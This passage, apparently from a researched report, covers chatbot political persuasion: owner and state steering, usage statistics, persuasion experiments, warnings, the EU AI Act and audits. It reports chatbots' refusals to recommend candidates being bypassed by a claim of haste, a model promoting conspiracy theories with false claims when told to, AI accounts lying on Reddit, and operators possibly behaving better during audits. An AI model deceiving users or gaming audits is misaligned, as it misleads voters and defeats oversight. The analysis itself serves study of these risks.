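Anyone can question a public chatbot and save its answers, so outsiders can often show that a company or a state has steered it. Surveys and company records can show how many people use chatbots for politics. But all of this is poor evidence of persuasion, because it doesn't show what users would have believed without the chatbot. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot about a candidate in October and votes for him in November may have favoured him since June.

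### Steering by owners and states

In May 2025, Grok suddenly began making claims about South Africa, in one of the clearest public cases of someone changing a chatbot's politics. xAI said that somebody had altered the system prompt on 14 May, without permission and against company rules, to direct Grok's answers on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, but nobody has shown that he was involved. If xAI's account is right, one employee was able to change the answers of a chatbot with millions of users, though only for a matter of hours.

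Grok's owner, Elon Musk, intervened openly in July 2025, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. It reported in September that more than half of the answers had moved to the right between May and July, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. Musk could evidently change Grok's politics within days, but he could not move every answer the way he wanted.

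Since 2023, China has required public AI services by law to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from 2024, companies test their models on a bank of forbidden questions and a bank of permitted ones. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of the permitted ones, which discourages companies from making models that refuse everything political.

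In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while the American models refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

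Users can infer from a refusal that the subject is sensitive, and they may look elsewhere. They get no such hint from a short or false answer, which makes it a better tool for soft control. But these tests measure what the models produce, and nobody has measured how much the models change Chinese opinion. That would be hard because the Chinese state also censors the newspapers and websites that a user might otherwise consult.

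### Slants that nobody ordered

A model can also pick up a state's views from its training data. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found that public training datasets contained large amounts of Chinese state media and that commercial models had memorised distinctive propaganda phrases. The models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

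That difference could reflect how Chinese speakers write about their country. To check, the team gave an open model extra training on state media, and its answers about the Chinese government became more positive. Propaganda can therefore cause such a slant, though the experiment doesn't show how much it contributes to the slant in commercial models.

Presumably, Chinese officials wrote most of these articles for Chinese readers, and companies collected them as examples of Chinese text. If so, nobody chose the models' slant, and it fails the first test for soft control. That could change, since a government that knows about the effect has a reason to publish more propaganda for models to train on.

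American models also have a slant. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Competing companies' models share this slant, so a user who switches chatbots still encounters it. The slant more likely comes from similar training data and methods than from a common plan.

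A company can try to remove a slant with the same methods that could create one. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes rewarding Claude in training for treating political viewpoints with equal depth, then instructing it to do the same in its system prompt. On the company's own test of even-handedness, two of its models scored 95 and 96 per cent. The test can detect a model that defends one side at length and gives the other a single sentence, but it would probably miss one that treated both sides equally on every question while tending to bring up subjects that favoured one of them.

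Regular records of chatbots' answers help show when those answers changed. Before the 2024 presidential election, MIT researchers put 12,000 questions to a dozen models nearly every day and collected more than 16 million answers (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders can use such a record to match a shift in the answers to a new model or an edited prompt. But answers may also depend on who is asking. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a later MIT project on this problem, whose leaders thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

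### How many people ask about politics

The best usage figures come from Anthropic, and they vary widely with the definition of politics and the date.

| Period in 2026 | What counted | Share of US conversations with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Politics or public records as the main topic | about 0.5% |
| One week in September | Touching on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
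| Same week | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Same week | Asking whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% |
| Election Day, 3 November | Touching on politics | about 10% |
| Election Day | Elections or voting | more than 5% |

The spring figure comes from Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an independent analysis of data that Anthropic released. The September figures come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which drew on 250,000 conversations, and the November figures come from its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). At most about 25 conversations in the September sample were requests for voting advice, so the figure for those requests is rough.

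Elections lead people to ask chatbots more about politics. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later. The share of conversations that were about politics rose by about 20 per cent in the early states relative to the others, while conversations about personal finance and world affairs showed no similar rise.

Survey evidence suggests much wider use than these percentages seem to imply. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. That figure would include people who only checked when the polls close, and some respondents may have counted the AI summaries that search engines now show.

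The survey counted people, while Anthropic counts conversations, so a tiny share of conversations can include a large share of users. At September's rate, someone who uses Claude 200 times before an election, mostly for work, would have about one conversation about the election. Neither figure represents everybody well, because Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's and survey respondents may misremember what they used.

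### Chatbots as political advisers

Most political requests are for facts. Free Systems found that only 3 per cent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. But people also use chatbots to decide which facts to believe, and a person who asks a chatbot to settle an argument has already decided to give its answer some weight. In a poll reported by Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and elections, 43 per cent of voters who had used or might use AI for political information chose fact-checking as a use.

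Chatbots often get election facts wrong, though the error rates depend on what the testers count.

- For McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, an NPR report, the main figure was 13.9 per cent. That was the share of answers on voting logistics that were wrong or outdated in a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.
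- ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) counted incomplete answers too and reached 29 per cent. It judged that 12 per cent could mislead a voter.
- In Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the figure is 90 per cent, but that covers any failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 per cent of the election answers contained a factual error.

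These errors can cause people to lose their vote, but most of them are poor evidence of control. If a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline for a district in Michigan, for example, it misleads supporters of both parties.

Advice on whom to vote for is closer to steering. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an NPR report, describes how NPR's reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York and asked five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five declined at first, but the reporters got past most of the refusals by saying they were in a hurry. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI then gave the liberal and the conservative lists matched to their stated preferences. None of the chatbots gave the independent a list, and Gemini didn't give one to any of the three voters.

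The lists show that the refusals were weak, but not that the chatbots pushed users toward one political side. A chatbot that directs liberals to liberal candidates and conservatives to conservative ones mostly helps people do what they already wanted. OpenAI objected that the reporters had set out to get a particular response and that few voters use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic's September figure suggests that such use is also rare with Claude, at least across conversations in general.

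Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask Claude to weigh the options or help them decide in judicial races and on ballot measures than in other contests. Voters in those contests often know little about the choices and may see few advertisements, and the experiments suggest that people are easiest to persuade on unfamiliar questions. An operator who wanted to steer votes through a popular chatbot would probably gain more by targeting a dozen state judgeships than a presidential race.

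### How campaigns use chatbots

Some campaigns in the 2026 midterms ran their own AI chatbots to text voters. A person normally writes and sends the opening message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

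Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7 per cent of targeted voters responded, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If a campaign texted 100,000 people at those rates, about 1,700 would answer and 170 to 340 would have a long conversation. Even if one in ten of those conversations won a vote, the campaign would gain only 17 to 34 votes.

Vendors give higher numbers. Marty Santalucia of the texting firm Vector Political told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026). He said his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both rates could be true if the firm texted each voter several times. These figures come from someone selling the product, and they measure replies, which may be complaints.

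The texts may help campaigns more by collecting information than by persuading voters. A candidate who learns that half the replies in one county mention hospital closures can change the next speech and leaflet. This gives voters some influence over the candidate, but the campaign also learns which arguments to try on them.

Other political actors try to change what public chatbots say. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so an outsider can publish pages for them to find. Practitioners call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation. Bot Mutiny reports that campaigns and influence operations are doing it, and that ChatGPT has cited websites that posed as local news while promoting Democratic candidates for the House.

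Planting pages for chatbots to find should work best where there is little else to read. Thousands of pages discuss a presidential candidate, so one more will hardly matter. There may be only three about a county judge, so a campaign that publishes two more has written much of what a chatbot can find. People also ask for help most often with small contests. But chatbots sometimes reject what planted pages say. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false foreign narratives about three-quarters of the time. A flattering but true page about a judge would be much harder to catch.

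### Why nobody can find a large effect

Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in politics in November 2026 and found none, though some should have appeared by then if AI is as persuasive as the experiments suggest. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, about 90 per cent of it Republican. If AI had succeeded in persuading voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, polls underestimated the Democrats in key races by about four points.

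This is weak evidence about chatbots because an AI-generated advertisement, unlike a chatbot, can't answer a viewer's objections. The election also had no control group. If the advertisements had won Republicans half a point while anger about prices cost them five, the result would have looked much the same. The result does count against any claim that AI advertising was decisive in 2026.

Foreign influence operations give Tadepalli a better case, because the people who run them have few scruples and strong reasons to try. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, in 2024, described five of them. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Those operations used much weaker models than today's. When Anthropic tested its models in 2026 with safeguards removed,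 the two strongest each completed more than half the tasks in an influence campaign without human prompting. Completing the tasks does not mean a campaign will win an audience, but an operation that fooled people might not appear in a company's report.

Tadepalli and Simon both blame the difficulty of getting people's attention outside an experiment. Simon expects this to limit good uses too, such as a health service trying to get smokers to quit. If they are right, better models won't help much, because a voter who deletes the text doesn't read the argument.

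In an unauthorised experiment on Reddit, University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI accounts to argue on a forum where members post an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch reports that the accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. They also lied, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The forum's members had not signed up for a study, so AI persuasion can work outside the laboratory. But they had asked strangers to argue with them, so the AI already had their attention, which fits Simon's explanation. Linch gives more weight to AI's weak effects in the real world than to the experiments, and guesses that its overall persuasive ability lies between that of an ordinary person and a typical professional.

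The main reply is that Tadepalli looked in the wrong place. Advertisements and fake accounts leave public traces, but chatbot conversations are private, and the companies that store them have little reason to let outsiders search them for influence. There is also less need to win a user's attention when the user starts the conversation, as a voter does by asking about a ballot measure. However, the eight-week experiment showed that such conversations seldom arise on their own.

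Slow change is also hard to attribute. Suppose half of all adults use a chatbot with a slight lean that shifts each user's opinion by half a point a year. Average opinion would shift by a quarter of a point a year, while a typical poll of 1,000 people can be off by 3 points. After eight years the shift would be 2 points, and by then a recession or a war might explain it equally well.

This reply shows that a small effect could escape notice, not that one exists. A company that moved opinion by a quarter of a point a year could decide a close election, but it would not control what a population thinks. The lack of visible effects is a serious objection to claims about campaign texts and fake accounts, but a much weaker one to claims about chatbots that people consult by choice.

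### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The claim about attention is fairly easy to test. A campaign could randomly assign voters to receive AI texts, texts from volunteers, or no texts. Researchers could check turnout in American states' public voting records rather than rely on anyone's memory, and could survey voters about which candidate they chose. If AI texts did no better than volunteers' texts across several hundred thousand voters, Tadepalli and Simon would be right about texting.

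To measure slow influence, researchers need to compare people exposed to a slant with similar people who weren't. Fox News made such a comparison possible because it reached some American towns but not others before the 2000 election, for reasons that had little to do with their politics. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) compared the two groups of towns and estimated that the channel had raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, an effect too small to pick out in national polls.

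Sudden changes to a chatbot also offer a chance to test for slow influence. When Grok's answers shifted in July 2025, researchers who had been surveying the same people for a year could have compared regular Grok users with users of other chatbots, before and after the change. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who choose Grok may respond differently to the news. A company could run a better test by introducing new political instructions for its chatbot to a random half of its users first and surveying both halves for a year. If the chatbot's answers to the two groups differed measurably in slant but the groups' opinions stayed the same, even among people who often asked about politics, the case for slow influence would be very weak. A gap in opinion that widened from one survey to the next would be the first direct evidence for it.

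## What weakens AI persuasion

An operator's influence also depends on how well people and institutions can resist it. People may resist falsehoods to some extent even without safeguards, if chatbots argue less persuasively for false views than for true ones. Warnings, laws, company rules and outside tests could strengthen that resistance.

### Arguing for and against the same theory

Early studies suggested that truth had an advantage, but they could not show whether accuracy had helped the chatbots persuade, because the chatbots argued only for the accurate side. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot argue with people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Bonnefon and Bago, in *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, note that belief fell by 20 per cent on average among more than 2,000 believers and that the drop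 lasted at least two months. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had similar success with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud.

In the 2026 study mentioned earlier, Costello and colleagues asked each of 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory, typically for five to ten minutes. In every version but one, they allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief and how many of the chatbot's supporting claims an AI fact-checker rated as false.

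| Model | Case for the theory | Case against it | False claims in the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it promoted the theories about as effectively as it debunked them, with or without its usual safeguards. Debunking did produce very large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points away from their theory after hearing the case against it, while 7 per cent moved that far towards it after hearing the case for it. But people rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking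 to it. This may be because they had picked theories they half believed, so the debunking chatbot had to contradict them.

Asking GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory by about 60 per cent but did not measurably reduce the effect of arguing against one. Some of that reduction came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model did not really argue for the theory as instructed, often because it ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept about two-thirds of its usual effect.

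GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without any such request. When the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it tried to do so in only 21 per cent of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others, so belief fell by 14 points on average. This shows a company can build a capable model that resists spreading conspiracy theories. But the company could remove this safeguard, so it mainly protects the public from the company's customers.

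Corrections also worked. After people heard a chatbot argue for a theory, the researchers told them the chatbot might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is close to a best case, because the correction came within minutes and the second chatbot had both the full conversation and the first one's instructions. Someone misled by a commercial chatbot months before an election is unlikely to get a similar correction before voting.

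People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. After an AI argued against a theory, the share who would post in support of it on social media fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After an AI argued for a theory, the share who would post in support rose by about 9 points with Claude and with Grok, though either increase could be due to chance. People may worry about looking foolish, which would slow the spread of a false belief. That worry offers less protection in a secret ballot.

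### Warnings and suspicion

Experience with AI may provide some protection. Across the four conspiracy experiments, people were harder to persuade if they often used AI and easier to persuade if they trusted it more. Age made no reliable difference. Several teams have tested whether a short message can make people more resistant to AI persuasion.

Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Participants discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. Some first read a four-sentence warning that chatbots can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

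In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group received no notice, another saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its persuasive goal.

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether suspicion of political bias weakens AI persuasion. They had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken economic belief, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, with ChatGPT. Before the conversation, one group saw no message, and a second read that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A fourth read the same claim about the training data, saw a photograph of OpenAI's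 Sam Altman with a politician from that party, and read about Altman's political donations and statements.

| What people learned before the conversation | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Chatbots can be prompted to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | 48% |
| The content is AI-generated (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | None detected |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | About 50% |
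| AI may be biased despite developers' efforts (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | None detected |
| The training data favours the other party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's links to that party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 28% |

The two messages that had no detectable effect gave people little reason to think the chatbot was taking a side. In the British study, at least 98 per cent of every group knew they were talking with an AI, so the label told them almost nothing new. The message about developers' efforts presented bias as an accident. The messages that weakened persuasion told people someone might be using the chatbot to persuade them, or that it favoured their opponents.

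Orchinik and Rand's 48 per cent may overstate the warning's effect, because it averages the percentage reductions across topics. When they averaged the reductions in points, the warning reduced opinion change by 2.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Opinions in the control groups moved 8.4 points on average, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. However, the chatbots mostly argued against people's starting views, so some of the 8.4 points may be ordinary inconsistency between people's two answers, which a warning could not prevent. The British result is simpler to interpret. Opinions moved 12.6 points without a notice and 6.3 points when people saw the chatbot's instructions.

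People who saw a warning still engaged with the conversation. In the British study, people shown the instructions wrote slightly more messages than the group with no notice. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants also wrote more and argued back more after the strongest warning. But both studies required a minimum amount of conversation, and in ordinary use some people would probably leave as soon as they saw such a notice.

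Suspicion can also stop people from accepting accurate corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to be truthful and to argue for the consensus among academic economists. Among people who saw no message, 34 per cent fully abandoned their mistaken belief, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw the strongest message. A party leader who calls a popular chatbot biased could therefore weaken its owner's influence over the party's supporters, but would also make it harder for the chatbot to correct the leader's own false claims.

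Disclosure does not always weaken AI persuasion. In the book-shopping experiment described earlier, Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent without the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Shoppers may not mind promotion when all the books look reasonable, whereas voters who learn that a chatbot works for a campaign may resist it because they already hold an opinion.

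Longer training may help too. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that an exercise of about 15 minutes, in which people role-played a language model in training, reduced the odds that AI would persuade them. It also raised their AI literacy scores, but those scores did not predict who resisted, so it is unclear why the exercise worked.

None of these results shows that protection lasts through months of use. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that a notice may lose its effect as people get used to it, as most people now click past cookie banners. They also point out that disclosure depends on what the operator chooses to report. An operator who wants to persuade people secretly has no reason to show them the instructions it gave the AI.

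### Misleading with true facts

A chatbot can mislead people without making a false claim. Suppose a city council wants to sell its water company, and its chatbot tells residents that bills fell for two years after a neighbouring city sold its own. This is true, but the chatbot leaves out that bills there then doubled. A fact-checker who examined each sentence would find no false statements.

Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to mislead "paltering". *JANUS* (2026) tests whether language models do this. It draws on research showing that people's judgements can also depend on the order of the arguments, the precision of the numbers, and which of two equivalent descriptions they hear. For example, "nine in ten patients survive" sounds better than "one in ten patients dies".

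The conspiracy experiments suggest that this method works. Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of conversations in which the chatbot's claims were most accurate on average. When the chatbot promoted a theory in those conversations, belief still rose by 11 to 12 points in the first two experiments and by 5 points in the one that required accuracy. Claude also changed belief at least as much as Gemini and Grok did, though the share of its claims that were false was about half theirs. These comparisons are not conclusive because the researchers did not randomly vary accuracy within each experiment. But GPT-4o also increased belief when the researchers told it to use only accurate claims, and more than 90 per cent of its checked claims in those conversations were not false.

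An accuracy rule would probably weaken persuasion less in ordinary politics than in these experiments. The fact-checker rated 91 per cent of participants' conspiracy theories as false, so an honest chatbot had little good evidence to offer for them. But a political question such as whether to sell a water company has plenty of true arguments on both sides. An operator following the rule might lose some persuasive power, since making chatbots more persuasive tends to make them less accurate, but could still argue for either side.

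A rule against misleading selection of facts would be much harder to enforce. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people and AI models sorted persuaders' statements into categories. They agreed least about which statements were misleading but technically true, scoring 0.36 on one measure of agreement and 0.44 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. To fine a company for leaving out a fact, a regulator would first have to show that the fact mattered, and the two sides of a political question often disagree about which facts matter.

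### The European ban

The EU's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, dates the ban from 2 February 2025 and notes that authorities must judge each case on its facts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
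2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban is broad in some respects and can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. *Recital 29*, which explains the ban's purpose, includes harm that builds up over time and techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The Commission's guidelines also cite a consumer-law ruling that accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a decision. A chatbot that misleads by choosing which accurate facts to present could therefore meet the second condition.

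The ban requires significant harm, so it does not cover most political persuasion. The guidelines mainly discuss physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, though they allow for wider harm to society in some cases. A resident persuaded to support the sale of a water company has suffered none of the main kinds. The guidelines also say the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking, because it is unlikely to cause significant harm, which implies that even hidden steering can be legal if its results are good for people.

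The ban does not apply to influence that is pleasant, accurate and disclosed. The guidelines treat persuasion as lawful if it is open about its aims and leaves people free to decide, and *Recital 29* says that ordinary advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. This seems right for a free society, since a ban on open argument would cover much of politics. But it also means the law would permit soft control that relied on open and accurate persuasion.

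The penalties may also matter less for governments than for companies. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, and how much, so a government that used a chatbot to steer its citizens might face no fine.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has also required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that labeling a chatbot as AI did not reduce persuasion. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor but do not cover chatbots. A similar rule for chatbots would make hidden persuasion illegal. Persuasion with that kind of disclosure would remain lawful, and in their experiment it still had half the effect.

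### Company policies and outside tests

Some companies' published policies cover more than the law does. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, barred them from steering users towards an agenda through selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude rules out creating false impressions with technically true statements. Neither rule requires proof of harm. A neutrality rule could therefore stop a company's general-purpose chatbot from pushing one side of an issue, even if the chatbot was pleasant and accurate.

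The policies allow persuasion that someone openly asks for, such as a speech for a debating competition. Models do not always follow the policies. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where Costello and colleagues told it to, and many of its claims were false. A company can also rewrite its own policy, so the policy is a weak protection against the company itself. Others can avoid the policy by running an open model on their own computers.

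Outside auditors can compare chatbots' answers to the same prompts without relying on a company's promises. They can find a slant even in accurate answers, because they compare which facts each chatbot includes as well as checking whether those facts are right.

An audit can find a hidden instruction even if it affects few conversations. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations. An auditor who held 100 similar conversations would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one such remark (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰). A single remark about basic income looks innocent, so to recognise it as part of a campaign, the auditor would have to check whether such remarks were more frequent than in another chatbot, or in the same chatbot a month earlier.

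The auditor must also receive the same answers as ordinary users. That is harder if a chatbot adapts to months of stored conversations, which a new test account does not have. An operator could also try to detect audits and behave better during them, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives and logs, which companies usually keep private. A law could give auditors that access, which would let them check a company's disclosures against its actual instructions.

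An audit could measure the slant of a pleasant, accurate and openly partisan chatbot, but it could not stop people from using the chatbot. If a party tells its members that its chatbot argues for the party's policies, an auditor who confirms this exposes nothing hidden.

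## What the studies do not measure

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people rate a statement, talk with a chatbot and rate the statement again. These ratings are survey answers, which can change for reasons other than a change of belief. Even if thousands of people did change their beliefs, that would not show that anyone controlled them.

### When answers move but beliefs do not

Suppose a man who opposes a sugar tax spends ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for one. When researchers ask his opinion again, he can easily guess why. He may rate the tax a few points higher out of politeness, or because repeating his first answer feels stubborn, and still vote against it. The psychologist Martin Orne described this problem in 1962, using the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that reveal to participants what an experimenter hopes to find. Researchers call the resulting distortion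 a demand effect.

An active control does little to account for participants who change their answers out of politeness. Talking with a chatbot about autumn accounts for the effects of chatting with a machine and answering twice, but people in that group have heard no argument and have nobody to oblige. Comparisons between persuaders are less affected by this problem. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with debaters and canvassers, both groups of participants heard arguments for a position, so if politeness added 2 points to every answer, the AI's lead would stay the same. The team also avoided asking participants whether they thought their partner was human, because most had several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones.

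Direct tests suggest that demand effects are usually modest. Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson (2019) repeated five survey experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. Knowing this didn't change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers had no consistent effect. Jonathan de Quidt and colleagues (2018) tried similar hints on 11 standard tasks and estimated that demand could typically account for about 0.13 standard deviations. If that applied to chatbots, it would be about a third of the effect of the overt conversation about basic income (0.36), but none of those tasks involved a ten-minute conversation with a partner that answered every objection.

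Researchers can also ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about, as *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) did in an experiment on AI-assisted writing. This identifies only those who guessed the purpose and admit it. Excluding them can also make the groups less alike, since people who heard an argument are more likely to guess.

The experiments with warnings give another reason to doubt that politeness explains most of the effect. If people changed their answers to please the researchers, warning them that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them shouldn't have made them change less. But in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, warnings cut the effect by 48 per cent, or 46 per cent excluding the one warning that may have caused uneven dropout. However, participants warned about manipulative chatbots might have guessed that the researchers wanted to see some resistance, and resisted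 to please them.

Follow-up surveys are weaker evidence of a lasting change in opinion than they seem. A month later, people have probably forgotten much of the conversation, but the same researchers are asking the same question, and some people will remember their last answer and repeat it. A better design hides the connection between the survey and the attempt to persuade. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla did this in their 2015 study of canvassing in Miami by first recruiting voters for a series of surveys that looked unrelated to the canvassing. The largest chatbot trials, by contrast, put the conversation inside the survey.

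Official records can also help test whether participants give the answers they think researchers want. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US election, 73 per cent of respondents recognised that the study was partly about how online creators affect political attitudes. The researchers used turnout records to identify the 28 per cent of participants who said they had voted but had not. These participants had already given one flattering answer, so they seemed the most likely to give others. The intervention affected their politics nearly as much as everyone else's, which is evidence against a large demand effect. Chatbot researchers could use the same check wherever turnout records are public.

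Actions are harder to fake than ratings, though a participant can also sign a petition out of politeness. Demand effects probably inflate the main reported shifts in opinion somewhat. They are less likely to explain the differences between chatbots, because participants should want to please the researchers about equally whichever chatbot they talked to.

### Changing one's mind freely

A change in how someone rates a policy does not show whether they have lost any freedom. Suppose a nurse supports a night-time curfew for teenagers until a chatbot shows her that most of the offences she is worried about happen in the afternoon. Her rating of the curfew might fall by 30 points, but she has lost no freedom, because she heard a relevant fact and judged it for herself. Now suppose a man's assistant has for years left out anything that might make him reconsider his views. He has more to complain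 about than the nurse does, even though his rating does not move at all.

The size of a shift in opinion doesn't show whether the influence was legitimate. A better sign is whether people keep their new view once they know how they came to hold it. Researchers could reveal the operator's instructions a week after the conversation and ask participants for their views again. Similarly, in the book-shopping experiment, some people gave up the book they had chosen after learning it was sponsored. This test might be too lenient in politics, because some people would stick to a new opinion out of pride.

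The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. On this view, a company that could slant the only assistant a population relied on would have power over that population even if it never did so. A persuasion trial can't detect this unused power, because it measures influence on a particular occasion. Control is a lasting ability, and evidence of it has to come from other facts, such as who can edit the system prompt, how soon outsiders would notice slanting, and how easily users could leave.

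Pettit's standard does not necessarily condemn every popular newspaper and search engine. He objects to power that nobody can check, so a company that faced audits, courts and serious rivals would be much less of a threat to freedom.

### Deliberation as a standard

People who disagree about taxes may still agree on a fair way to discuss them. Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx built *DeliberationBench*, published in March 2026, on that idea. Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the participants again to see how their opinions have changed.

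The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine concerned taxes, benefits, energy or voting, and the other 36 concerned chatbots themselves, such as whether they should seem as human as possible. The researchers then had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed one of the topics, and the rest discussed travel. In the policy discussions, the models' only standing instruction was not to reveal which model they were. Nobody told the models to persuade, so the study is closer to ordinary use than most persuasion experiments.

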